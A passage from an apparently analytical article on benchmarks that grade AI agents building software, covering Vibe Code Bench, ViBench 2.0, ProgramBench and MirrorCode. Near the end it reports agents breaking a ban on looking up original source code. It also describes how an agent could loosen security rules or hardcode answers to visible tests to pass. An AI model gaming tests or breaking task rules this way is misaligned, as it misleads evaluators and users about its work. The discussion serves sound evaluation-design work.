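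*Repo0* followed in August 2026 with newer models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, each evaluating the other's projects. Two engineers first removed the remaining hints about structure and interfaces from the descriptions. On the three projects in the main results, the originals now passed 94% to 96% of tasks, which suggests that the procedure had become more accurate. With GPT-5 mini, Repo0's version of requests, a library for sending web requests, passed only 51% of the tasks, even though it covered all 22 categories and the vote found a match for every task.

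*Closing the Loop* (2026), a follow-up to ZeroRepo, gives the agent a planning graph extracted from the original code. Its results measure how well an agent builds from a known design, so they can't show whether agents have become better at deciding what to build.

### What each remedy stops measuring

With RepoCraft, the agent doesn't have to guess names, but it still has to guess features. One Django task checks that the project keeps spatial indexes, which speed up geographic searches, consistent with changes to the database. A good web framework with no geographic features would fail that task. An agent that recognises PyWebEngine as Django has an advantage. Coverage therefore measures how closely the agent's idea of a web framework resembles Django, and no RepoCraft score measures whether the software would suit a particular user.

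In SWE-Clar, the client has specific wishes that the agent can discover by asking. Every open question has one right answer, fixed before the conversation begins. But a real client might not care whether the expense tracker prints a message or nothing when a period has no expenses, and might prefer not to be asked. SWE-Clar doesn't reward an agent for judging which details to ask about and which it can sensibly settle itself.

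The implementation score also combines two abilities, finding out what the client wants and building it. Evaluators can separate them by running the same tasks with complete requirements, but Li and colleagues did this for only two of the nine models. GPT-6 Astra failed 33 tasks, and nobody knows how many of them it would have completed if it had known every requirement.

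## Web applications tested through a browser (Vibe Code Bench and ViBench 2.0)

RepoCraft's evaluators search a project's code for functions that their tests can call. With a web application, evaluators can ignore the code and use the pages as a customer would. Most people who vibe code, which means describing software in ordinary language and leaving the code to an agent, build web applications. These made up 96% of the projects in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026).

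### Why an agent does the clicking

To click a button, a test script must first locate it, usually by an identifier in the page's code. E2EDev sets these identifiers in its specifications, and a benchmark called Web-Bench does something similar. *EvoWeb* (2026) quotes a Web-Bench request for a list of blogs that prescribes the class name `list-item` and a width of 300 pixels, details that someone who just wants a blog wouldn't normally specify.

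Suppose two agents build the expense tracker as a website. One puts the month's total at the top of the home page, and the other puts it behind a menu labelled "Reports". A script that looks for an element named `month-total` fails on both, even though a person would find either total in seconds.

A browser agent can usually find it too. The agent is a language model that looks at the page, reads an instruction such as "check the total for March", and decides where to click and what to type, so the same test works for any layout. But evaluators then have to rely on a model's judgement as the oracle, which can be wrong.

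### One workflow, from specification to score

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 specifications for web applications. Of these, 24 describe applications for personal use, 45 describe products someone might start a business with, and 31 describe internal company tools. GPT-5 drafted each specification and its workflows, which are series of actions and checks that test the finished application. The benchmark has 964 workflows. Two product managers edited every task and checked that the specification covered everything the workflows test. The published scores come from a test set made up of half the specifications.

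One specification describes Zeeter, a small social network whose members write short posts, follow one another, and like and comment on posts. The feed must be sortable by Newest and Trending. The agent gets five hours, a terminal, a browser, and test versions of services that store data, send email and take payments. It chooses the page layout but must use a fixed set of main technologies, including React for the pages and Supabase for the database, because freely built applications varied too much to evaluate consistently at scale.

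When the agent has finished, the evaluators start the application and check that they can reach it. If they can't, every workflow fails. Otherwise, a browser agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 opens a fresh browser session for each workflow and carries out its substeps. The workflow for the feed's two orders has ten:

1. Sign up as a first member.
2. Publish post A.
3. Publish post B.
4. Sign out.
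5. Sign up as a second member.
6. Like post A.
7. Sign back in as the first member.
8. Choose Newest and check that B is above A.
9. Choose Trending.
10. Check that A is above B.

A workflow passes if at least 90% of its substeps succeed. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over the 50 applications in the test set.

Tran and colleagues chose the 90% threshold to allow for minor errors, but it gives every substep the same weight. If the Trending button sorts by date, exactly like Newest, only substep 10 fails, and the workflow passes with nine of its ten substeps successful. Two other Zeeter workflows have 11 substeps each, and only the last substep of each checks for notifications. A Zeeter with no real Trending order and an always-empty notifications page could therefore pass all ten published workflows and score 100%.

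Shorter workflows allow no failures, and they can reject applications that meet the specification. For example, the specification limits posts to 280 characters, and one six-step workflow tries to publish 281 and checks that the application refuses and shows a message. An application could instead stop accepting characters at the limit, as many websites do. This would satisfy the specification, but the application would show no message and could fail the workflow.

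### Results, and where the applications broke

When the paper appeared in March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the 16 models tested, with 61.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.6%. On 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard on Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* page with 93.8%, and GPT-5.3-Codex was 63rd. DeepSeek's models went from 5.1% for V3.2 to 87.7% for the October version of V4.1 Flash. That version builds an application for 58 cents on average, and grading the application costs $10 to $20.

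The failure analysis covers only the 16 earlier models. Their scores fell sharply when an application had to send email or take payments, as the table shows.

| Services the application needs | Applications | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 37 | 71.3% | 63.6% | 34.2% |
| Email only | 4 | 55.0% | 46.3% | 23.2% |
| Payments only | 2 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
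| Both | 7 | 29.6% | 41.6% | 13.5% |

Payments require several systems to stay consistent. The application records a pending payment, sends the buyer to a page run by the payment company Stripe, checks with Stripe that the money arrived, and then updates its own database. If any step fails, the buyer may have paid for nothing. Only 13 applications in the test set need either service, and they may be more complicated in other ways, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the services.

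Tran and colleagues also sorted the failed workflows by cause, leaving out applications that did not start. Missing features caused 46.7% of these failures. Authorization problems, such as a sign-up form that didn't work or a user who couldn't get the right role, caused 20.4%. In 14.8%, the application blocked an action it should have allowed. Faulty data or server logic caused only 1.9%.

In a browser, a feature that the agent wrote but never connected to a page looks the same as one it never wrote. This may partly explain why missing features make up a larger share of failures here than in E2EDevBench (32.4%), where the judge could read the code.

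Authorization problems lower scores more than their share suggests. Every published Zeeter workflow requires the browser agent to sign up, so a broken sign-up form can give an otherwise complete application a score of zero. Of the applications built by the five best models, 12.8% scored zero and 8.8% scored 100%. For the five worst models, 73.2% scored zero, including the 14.0% that never started. According to Tran and colleagues, better models had higher averages mainly because fewer of their applications scored zero.

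### Do agents that test in a browser build better software?

Agents can open the application in a browser while they build it. Models that made more browser calls per application tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.72. The number of edits had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.09). GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex made 9.4 and scored 37.9%.

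The data from Tran and colleagues can't establish their claim that self-testing explains the gap between these two models, because a more capable model may both test more and write better code. The correlation stays at 0.72 after they allow for the time each model spent, but that rules out only one alternative explanation. The correlation is based on only 16 models, several from the same developers. Even if the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.90.

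An experiment that changes only the browser would be better evidence. The paper's closest experiment, on 20 applications, removed the models' ability to see images. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse without it, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. However, removing this ability may have affected more than the models' testing.

*Partial Routing* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compares six set-ups on 15 applications from the first version of ViBench. A lead model works alone in one set-up and delegates part of the work in the other five. The best set-up scored 88.1, although its lead model opened a browser in only 1 of the 15 builds. The next best scored 87.9 with browser tests in 9 builds, and the lead model working alone scored 74.3 with browser tests in 3. Other models may have done some testing that these counts leave out, but a high score clearly did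 not require heavy browser use by the lead model.

### How far to trust the browser agent

Tran and colleagues checked the grader's accuracy by having people repeat its work on 18 applications, which three models had built from six specifications. Two reviewers from a pool of three carried out each of the 1,401 substeps by hand, without knowing which model had built the application. Four models then graded the same applications.

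The human reviewers agreed with one another on 88.6% to 93.6% of substeps. Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments matched theirs on 86.4% of substeps, Claude Sonnet 4.6's on 86.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's on 84.7% and GPT-5.2's on only 36.1%.

Random guessing would agree about half the time, so GPT-5.2's errors were partly systematic. The paper doesn't identify the cause, but grading a workflow cost 9 cents with GPT-5.2 and $1.48 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so GPT-5.2 may have stopped testing early. GPT-5.2 was a strong builder in the same study, so evaluators can't assume that a model that builds good software can also grade it.

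Agreement of 86% is close to what people achieve, but it is measured on substeps, while the score depends on whole workflows. The average workflow has about 10.5 substeps. If disagreements fell at random, the grader and a person would agree on every substep in only about one workflow in five. Real disagreements probably cluster, and the threshold keeps some of them from changing a workflow's result, so agreement on whole workflows should be much higher, though the study doesn't measure it.

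It also doesn't show in which direction the grader errs, or whether a Claude grader scores applications built by Claude models higher than they deserve. An OpenAI model came first in the paper's ranking, so any such bias was too small to put a Claude model first. It could matter more now, because the top eight models on the leaderboard are within about 4 points of one another and six of them are Claude models.

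Two further experiments separate random variation in building from random variation in grading. In one, three models each built six applications five times, and the grader tested each build once. In the other, the grader tested one fixed build of each application five times. Tran and colleagues attribute 92.5% of the variance to building for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92.1% for GPT-5.2 and 73.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

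These shares are slightly too high because the calculation doesn't subtract the grading noise in the scores of the new builds, each of which the grader tested only once. Subtracting it lowers the share for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 64% and changes the other two by less than a percentage point. Building still varies more than grading for all three models.

A single set of builds can give a misleading score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fixed builds averaged 37.6%, almost twice the 19.4% average for its fresh builds of the same six applications. The published scores use 50 applications, which evens out much of this random variation. Consistent grading can still be wrong, because a grader that misreads a page the same way every time will show no variance.

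### Products that grow one request at a time (ViBench 2.0)

Each Vibe Code Bench application comes from one specification, but people usually request changes after the first version. *EvoWeb* includes a website that collects a person's links in one place, developed over ten requests. In the sixth, the user asks to pin favourite links to the top and move others up or down. Three browser tests check the new feature, and a fourth checks that the preview page follows the new order. A fifth checks whether the agent has broken a feature from an earlier request, which let the user schedule when a link is visible.

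ViBench 2.0 applies the same idea to larger products. Replit, whose platform lets people build software by making requests to an agent, released it in November 2026. A coding agent builds 17 products that resemble widely used software, adding features over 241 requests, about 14 per product. A browser agent then runs 544 test plans, 32 per product. It tests only the finished products, so the coding agent can fix early mistakes without penalty, but readers can't tell from the results which request introduced a fault.

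A build succeeds only if it passes every plan, as in Zero2Repo. The three strongest of the nine models that Catasta tested passed up to 98% of plans, but passed every plan in at most 65% of builds. Each product has 32 plans, so if failures were independent, a 98% pass rate would mean about 52% of builds succeed. The failures therefore seem to cluster somewhat. No open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) produced a working product.

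Such a strict score needs a very reliable grader, because one that wrongly failed 1% of plans at random would reject more than a quarter of perfect products. Catasta describes the grading protocol as validated to keep the strict score reliable. The results also provide a partial check, since a model that passed 98% of the plans can have lost at most 2% of them to wrong rejections. But errors in 1% or 2% of plans could still account for many of the failed builds. The results don't put a similar limit on how many faulty features the grader accepted.

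Across three releases of one model family, the chance that a single build worked completely rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. These figures cover only the eight products Replit has made public. It keeps the other nine private, which helps prevent contamination but means outsiders can't rerun them.

Replit uses ViBench 2.0 to select the models for its own platform. It used the first version alongside online experiments with users to vet changes to its agent, as *Partial Routing* describes. Replit therefore has a good reason to want scores that match its customers' experience, but it also profits if people believe that agents can build complete products. The first version involved the same mix of interests, since the investment firm Georgian helped develop it and also invested in Replit, according to Georgian's *Vibe Check*.

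Agents score much lower on other long chains of requests. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tests them on 69 tasks in nine programming languages. Each task has 5 to 15 dependent steps, and each step is a request that takes several hours. The best of nine models solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 tasks were not solved by any model. Both the size of the steps and the kind of software differ from those in ViBench 2.0, so it is unclear from these results which difference matters more.

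### Security holes behind a working page

The Zeeter specification says that members can edit and delete only their own posts. One workflow's stated purpose is to verify this rule. In its eight substeps, a member writes, edits and deletes a post. Nobody tries to change another member's post, so an application that lets every member delete any post would pass.

Even a browser test that checked for unauthorized access could check only what the page allows. A web page built with Supabase can send requests straight to the database, and an attacker can send the same kind of requests without using the page. The database therefore needs rules, known as row-level security, that decide who may read or change each record. If an agent hides the delete button from strangers but leaves out these rules, the page looks safe, but the data is open to anyone who knows how to send requests to the database.

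Browser tests do detect rules that are too strict. Such rules were the most common cause of blocked actions, which made up 14.8% of Vibe Code Bench's failures. An agent could raise its score by loosening the rules until every workflow passed. The agent is instructed not to disable the rules, but no Zeeter workflow would detect it if it did.

To measure security, evaluators have to look for weaknesses directly. *SWE-WebDevBench* examined commercial platforms that build applications from descriptions, and none scored above 65% on security, against a target of 90%. Their scores for handling many simultaneous users were as low as 6%. Zeeter's workflows can't reveal that problem either, because the specification requires every important workflow to run in one browser session.

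*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in reconstructions of situations that had led to vulnerabilities. A solution counts only if it is both correct and secure, and the best agent managed this in 23.8% of cases. The result shows that strong coding agents could still repeat mistakes that people had made, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary applications are unsafe, because the situations are meant to make mistakes likely.

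### Speed, memory and maintainable code

A customer who clicks through a finished application also can't see how hard it will be to change. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) looked at three projects from each of three platforms. On average, about 60% of the lines in Replit's projects were duplicates, compared with at most 7% for v0 and none for Lovable. Someone who fixes a fault in duplicated code has to find and fix every copy. Lovable's code still needed the most repair work overall, an estimated 63 hours or so, mostly because it relied on outdated functions. Nine projects are too few to rank the platforms. ViBench 2.0 indirectly measures part of the difficulty of changing code, because an agent that writes tangled code has to build its next feature on top of it.

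Pan, Zhang and colleagues measure such qualities separately from correctness in RAL-Bench, a benchmark described in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026). A model receives a short description of one of 38 real Python projects and the names of its modules and packages, then writes the whole repository in one pass. It can't run or correct the code. The evaluators then test what the software does and compare it with the original project on five other qualities.

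Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the functional tests, with 43.9%, and the newest model, GPT-5.2, scored 41.8%. The models wrote their code without testing it, so these scores are a poor guide to agents that can test and repair their work. The scores also depend on how the project descriptions are worded. When Pan and colleagues clarified the descriptions, GPT-5.2 rose to 49.7%. Each project has only 10 to 19 functional tests, although one of the original projects has 109,500 lines.

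The table shows how the five qualities contribute to a combined score. The original project would score 82% under the paper's formulas, so a model's result is better compared with 82% than with 100%.

| Quality | How the evaluators measure it | Weight | Original project | Average of 11 standard models |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maintainability | An index of how complex the code is | 36% | 50% | 33.5% |
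| Security | High-risk warnings from a program that scans the code | 24% | 100% | 87.4% |
| Robustness | Tests with invalid or unexpected input | 16% | 100% | 70.9% |
| Efficiency | Running time | 12% | 100% | 34.5% |
| Resource use | Memory and processor load | 12% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Combined | Weighted sum | 100% | 82% | 52.3% |

Scores for efficiency and resource use are low partly because a project gets zero if it fails the tests that measure them. A low average can therefore reflect broken programs as well as slow ones.

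The security scores have the opposite weakness, because a scanner finds few problems in a program that does little. An empty repository would get full marks. GPT-3.5-Turbo, by far the oldest model in the comparison, passed only 29.8% of the functional tests but tied for the best security score, 97.4%.

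## Comparing a rebuilt program with the original (ProgramBench and MirrorCode)

If a working version of the software already exists, evaluators can give the same input to the original and the new program and compare the results, so a browser agent doesn't have to judge whether a page shows the right thing. Software engineers call this comparison differential testing. Two benchmarks from 2026, ProgramBench and MirrorCode, use it to grade programs that agents rebuild without seeing the source code. When ProgramBench appeared in May, no model could completely rebuild any of its 200 programs. A month later, one of the same models had a solve rate of 56% on MirrorCode.

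### One input, two programs

Suppose the expense tracker is an existing program and an agent has written a replacement. The evaluator starts both with no data, records 20.00 in March 2026 and 30.00 in March 2025, and runs `total 2026-03`. The original prints 20.00. The replacement ignores the year and prints 50.00. The evaluator can tell that the replacement is faulty without working out the right total, and can repeat the comparison with thousands of other inputs with little effort. Anthropic's C compiler project used an existing compiler in the same role.

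The comparison only works if the original program always gives the same output for the same input. If a program prints the current time, for example, the outputs of two runs would differ. The comparison also treats the original's bugs as correct behavior, so if the original has a rounding error, a replacement that rounds correctly will fail.

Evaluators don't need to write an interface contract, because the original program's commands already serve as one. The agent can choose any programming language, file structure and algorithm. No test calls a function by name, so naming one `month_total` can't make the agent fail.

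In both benchmarks, the agent can also run the original program while it works, but it can't read the program's code. It has some documentation as well. **This makes the result easier to grade than software built only from a written specification, but the task is different.** For example, the tracker's specification doesn't cover what `list` should do when a period has no expenses, but an agent with the original can run the command and copy the result.

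The agent can therefore run the original program to settle questions it would ask the simulated client in SWE-Clar, and the output is always right. But each run shows the result for only one input. The program prints 20.00 for March 2026, but not the rule behind that figure, so the agent has to choose inputs that distinguish between possible rules. A high score is good evidence that an agent can discover and reproduce behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it can work out what a customer's sentence means.

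### How ProgramBench gets its tests

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 open-source programs, most written in Rust, Go, C or C++. They range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database, the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, the smallest 212 and the largest 2.7 million.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the tests. It can read the source code, the documentation and any tests the developers wrote, and it can run the program. Each test gives the program an input and checks an output visible from outside the program, such as the text it prints, the files it creates or the exit code that reports success or failure. The agent measures coverage as it goes and adds tests for lines no test has run. It can spend at most $3 per program on this step.

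A checking tool then flags tests with weak conditions, such as those that look only at the exit code or search the output for a very short piece of text, and the agent revises them. Yang and colleagues discard any test that the original program doesn't pass every time, and any test that a dummy program passes. They also exclude programs that need the internet, such as a Wikipedia reader. The benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

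Unlike the builder, the test writer has read the source code, so it can test rare cases that someone running the program might never think to try. Yang and colleagues reviewed all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command or option missing from the program's documentation. A documented option can still behave in undocumented ways, but they argue that finding such behaviour is part of the challenge, since the builder could always have run the same command and seen the result. This standard of fairness is looser than Zero2Repo's, which requires the documents to state the behaviour that the tests check.

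### Running a line does not check its result

Yang and colleagues measured coverage on 100 of the programs. Their tests ran 79.7% of the lines of code on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. This comparison is not very demanding, because most of these projects have no dedicated suite that tests the whole program. The 12 projects that do have one allow a stricter comparison, and the table shows eight of them.

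| Program | What it does | Generated tests | Developers' tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Atlas | Manages database structures | 54.2% | 28.3% |
| Miller | Processes tables of data | 85.9% | 72.2% |
| zstd | Compresses files | 76.3% | 75.1% |
| jq | Searches and edits JSON data | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| PHP | Runs PHP programs | 61.6% | 64.6% |
| FFmpeg | Converts audio and video | 46.7% | 59.0% |
| Typst | Typesets documents | 65.7% | 85.1% |
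| Doxygen | Generates documentation from code | 13.0% | 24.8% |

These figures average 64.5% for the generated tests and 66.1% for the developers' tests across all 12 projects. The paper's text says that the generated tests fell more than 10 percentage points short on only two projects, but its table shows four: Doxygen, FFmpeg, Typst and lazygit.

When coverage is low, an agent could leave out much of what the program does and still pass. The tests for Doxygen, for example, never run 87% of its lines. High coverage is harder to interpret, because coverage counts the lines a test runs, whether or not the test checks what they produce. Suppose a test runs `total 2026-03` on the expense tracker and checks only that the program ends normally. It runs every line that calculates the total, but it would accept any total.

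The dummy program gives a rough measure of this problem. On average, it passed 18.5% of a program's tests without the tool that flags weak conditions and 3.7% with it. The team then removed the tests that the dummy still passed. However, a dummy is about the easiest faulty program to detect. A test that looks for the word "March" in the tracker's output would reject a dummy that prints nothing, but accept a wrong total. Working programs with small faults planted in them provide a harder check, and TestSuiteBench uses such mutants, made from ProgramBench programs.

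The tests also don't measure speed or memory use, so a rebuilt program could take a hundred times as long as the original and still pass. Yang and colleagues call their evaluation a "lower bound" on correctness, but their own explanation describes an upper bound. If every test is sound, a program fails only when it differs from the original, but it may also pass despite differing on inputs that nobody tested. The share of programs that pass can therefore be higher than the share that are correct, but not lower.

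### The first results, in May 2026

Yang and colleagues tested nine models in a deliberately simple harness. Each run had no internet access and was limited to six hours and 1,000 steps. No model passed all the tests for any program, even though the smallest original has only 212 lines. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Programs passing at least 95% of tests | Average model calls per task | Average cost per task |
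|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.0% | 16 | $0.33 |

Even the near-complete programs had many faults, since a program that passes 95% of 770 tests still fails about 38. The models did better on small utilities, such as the file manager nnn and the search tool fzf, than on FFmpeg or PHP. Programs that were hard for one model were usually hard for the others.

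In 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, the agent stopped because it judged its work finished, not because it reached the time or step limit. GPT 5.4 typically wrote almost its whole program in one step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never went back to change a file. It could have freely run its program alongside the original to compare them. The scores therefore partly measure how early a model stops looking for differences, as GPT-5's scores did on NL2Repo-Bench.

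The models' programs were also much shorter than the originals. Among the 207 solutions that passed at least 75% of their tests, the median had 1,173 lines in three files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Part of the difference may come from the language, since the models often used Python, which tends to need fewer lines than C or Go. Missing features, including some that no test checks, may also account for part of it.

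Stronger models have since replaced the ones at the top of this table, so the score of zero applies to the models of early 2026 in this harness.

### Fewer tasks, more checks (ProgramBench Vetted)

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, released later in 2026, offers 50 tasks of the same kind, made with a more elaborate process. Vetto audited the original benchmark and designed this process to prevent the problems it found, which concerned duplicate tests, environment quality, ways for agents to exploit the grading, and fairness.

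Duplicate tests give one behaviour too much weight in the test pass rate, though they don't affect the full-pass rate. Vetto also recommends these tasks for reinforcement learning, where duplicates would do more damage because a model would be rewarded many times for a single behaviour.

ProgramBench used one model to write its tests. Vetto uses five, in up to 15 separate attempts per program, so they are less likely to all miss the same behaviour. It keeps only tests that run reliably, pass on the original program and fail on a dummy program, then merges those that check the same thing.

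Other agents inspect the program, the environment and the tests for defects. If they find one that looks repairable, a repair agent makes a limited change, and the same inspector checks again. After repeated failures, a person decides what to do. Vetto also has agents try to cheat on the tasks before release, and people make the final decision on ambiguous cases.

Vetto runs models in ProgramBench's default harness, but with different tasks and tests. If a model scores higher on ProgramBench Vetted than another model did on the original ProgramBench in May, that doesn't necessarily mean it is better, because the tests may be fairer. More inspection can't settle every question of fairness, since the builder still has to discover much of the original program's behaviour by experiment.

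### MirrorCode and the gotree example

MirrorCode has only 25 programs but lets agents work on them for much longer. According to *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI developed the benchmark with METR, which also funded it. The programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, cryptography tools and software for biologists. Each has hundreds or thousands of tests, which come from the original program's test suite, real data and language models.

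Epoch AI gives the agent the documentation, a copy of the original program that it can run but not read, and example test inputs. The agent can also run its own program on the visible tests and see the score without ending the session. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent. A rebuilt program passes a test only if everything it prints, including error messages, matches the original's output character for character. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test, visible and hidden.

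One of the programs is gotree, a toolkit for phylogenetic trees, the diagrams that show how species are related. It has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251.

The best versions passed 2,000 of gotree's 2,001 tests, failing one edge case in a rarely used command that changes date annotations. Gotree therefore counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule, although Epoch AI describes the reimplementation as near-perfect. As with the near misses on Zero2Repo, how much the fault matters depends on whether a user needs that command.

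The tests aren't a random sample of what people do with gotree, because test writers favour commands they know about and cases they expect to cause trouble. If the sample were random, one failure in 2,001 tests would put the true failure rate below about 0.24%, or roughly one use in 420, with 95% confidence. Since it isn't, the real rate for a particular user could be higher or lower.

### Launch scores and the current leaderboard

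When MirrorCode launched, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the tested models reliably rebuilt the small programs, and even unsuccessful attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

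According to the MirrorCode paper, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, at least one model had a perfect run on 17 of the 25 programs. Four more programs had a run that passed over 99% of the tests, and gotree must be one of these. No run reached 99% on the remaining four. The agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and did badly on a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email.

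Reports differ on whether any model solved the largest programs. The Decoder reports that none did. Clark quotes the paper's statement that Claude Opus 4.7 successfully reimplemented pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. Both may be true, because Epoch AI also uses "reimplemented" for gotree, even though the rebuilt version failed a test.

Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard uses a different configuration from the paper's, which produced the launch scores.

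| | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | 15 medium and large programs |
| Languages the agent must write in | Six for small and medium programs | Two, generally Go and Ada |
| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens, except for large programs | 10 billion tokens |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

Epoch AI warns against comparing scores from the earlier evaluation with those on the leaderboard. Dropping the small programs tends to lower the average, since nearly every model could solve them, while the larger token budget tends to raise scores on medium programs. The time limit could also cut short the longest attempts. One run on a large program in the earlier evaluation lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Under the leaderboard's limit, Epoch AI would have stopped it after little more than a third of that time.

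The leaderboard figure is the average share of attempts that solve a program, over three attempts at each of 30 tasks. This is stricter than counting the programs that some model solved at least once. A customer usually pays for one attempt, and without the hidden tests they couldn't tell which of several attempts was perfect.

### Why the early results were so different

Claude Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 0% on ProgramBench and 56% on MirrorCode. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the tasks, the tests or the conditions under which it worked.

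Program size explains little of the gap. The median ProgramBench program is only about half as long as gotree, and no model completed even the smallest ones. Line counts are also only a rough guide to difficulty. Clark lists 87,000 lines for a MirrorCode program that selects and reorders table columns, which takes only a fraction of that much code. Stricter comparison doesn't explain the gap either, because MirrorCode requires an exact match for all printed output, while some ProgramBench tests check only for particular text.

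Running Claude Opus 4.7 cost $3.81 per program on ProgramBench and $251 on gotree, about 66 times as much. Higher limits on ProgramBench would probably not have closed this gap by themselves, since the model ended all 200 tasks on its own before reaching the existing limits.

Visible tests better explain why the agent kept working on MirrorCode. When the scoring tool reports that 40 tests still fail, the agent has evidence that it isn't finished and 40 inputs to investigate. On ProgramBench, it can compare its program with the original, but it has to come up with every input itself. If it never tries two expenses from the same month of different years, it won't discover that the total is wrong. MirrorCode's example inputs also show which parts of a large program the evaluators care about.

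NL2Repo-Bench provides some support for this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 3 libraries there without seeing the tests and 18 when it could see them. That experiment used Python libraries and a written specification, so the effect could be much larger or smaller here.

Unfair tests may also have lowered scores on ProgramBench. Each program has so many tests that even a very low rate of unfair ones would affect many programs. If one test in 1,000 required something that no agent could reasonably discover, and these tests were spread at random, 54% of programs with 770 tests would contain at least one.

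The benchmarks differ in all these ways, so their results can't show how much each difference contributes. Running the same model on MirrorCode without the visible tests, and then with a budget of $4, would separate the two most likely causes.

### When the model may already know the program

Both benchmarks use open-source programs, and models have probably seen much of the source code in training. This contamination doesn't make a rebuilt program less correct. If a model reproduces gotree's code perfectly from memory, the result behaves exactly like gotree. But the score is then weak evidence of how well the model would rebuild a company's private program, which it has never seen.

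Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did, so memorisation was apparently neither necessary nor sufficient for success. It could still have helped on some programs, and a screen can miss knowledge that a model uses but can't recite. Epoch AI doesn't rule this out, but expects the measured abilities to carry over to unfamiliar code.

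Another kind of check is to make the agent write in a different language from the original, so that it can't simply copy remembered code. When Yang and colleagues did this on ProgramBench, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other models' scores barely changed. The drop for the Claude models is consistent with reliance on memory, but they may also just write worse programs in the languages they switched to. The improvement for the GPT models suggests that the choice of language itself affects scores. When models couldn't use the original's language, they wrote 51% of their programs in Python, up from 36%.

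MirrorCode routinely tests agents on writing programs in several languages. Its leaderboard includes Ada, which has far less public code than Go. An agent that rebuilds a Go program in Ada has to translate any code it remembers, though remembering the design or an obscure rule could still help.

Vetto argues that a model that has seen a program's code can't necessarily retrieve it from the program's behaviour. It compares this with the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. The comparison makes the argument plausible, but it doesn't measure how much models remember about any of these programs.

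### Cheating when the internet was available

An agent with internet access can look for the source code instead of having to remember it. Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted access but explicitly forbade them to look up the source code or reuse the original program. Nine language-model judges, three from each of three model families, read the record of every run. A run counted as cheating if at least five of the nine found a violation.

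The judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's, 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 1% of GPT 5 mini's. For the first three models, looking up source code made up 79% to 95% of the violations. Differential testing can't detect these lookups, because a program built from the original's code produces the original's output. A grader therefore also has to examine how the agent worked.

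That examination was unreliable because the judges often disagreed. For the three models with high cheating rates, they disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. Their overall agreement score was 0.57, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means complete agreement. The majority found that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 21% of tasks, but at least one judge dissented on 57%. So on at least 36% of its tasks, between one and four judges saw a violation that the majority did not. The true rate could be well above or below 21%.

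Many disagreements came from unclear rules. In one case, an agent read the code of third-party libraries that the original program uses, but not the code of the program itself. Five judges called this cheating and four called it legitimate. In another, an agent consulted public documentation for the program, which four judges called cheating and five called legitimate. Adding judges would not settle such cases without clear rules on which sources an agent may use.

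Yang and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on instructions and detection, so they cut off internet access for the benchmark itself. They also prevent agents from reading the original program's code, start each task in a clean environment without the project's history, and remove copies of the original before grading. For MirrorCode, Epoch AI similarly grades the agent's code in a separate environment that does not contain the original, and keeps the scoring out of the agent's reach.

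Epoch AI also told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded against the current safeguards. This is better evidence that the safeguards work than finding no cheating in ordinary runs, where an agent may not have tried. A stronger agent might still find a weakness that the tested agents missed.

### Passing the visible tests without solving the task

MirrorCode's visible tests help agents find their mistakes, but they also allow another kind of false success. Suppose the expense tracker has 100 tests and the agent can see 66 of them. The agent could write a program that recognises those 66 inputs and prints the recorded answers. This program would pass 66% of the tests without adding up any expenses.

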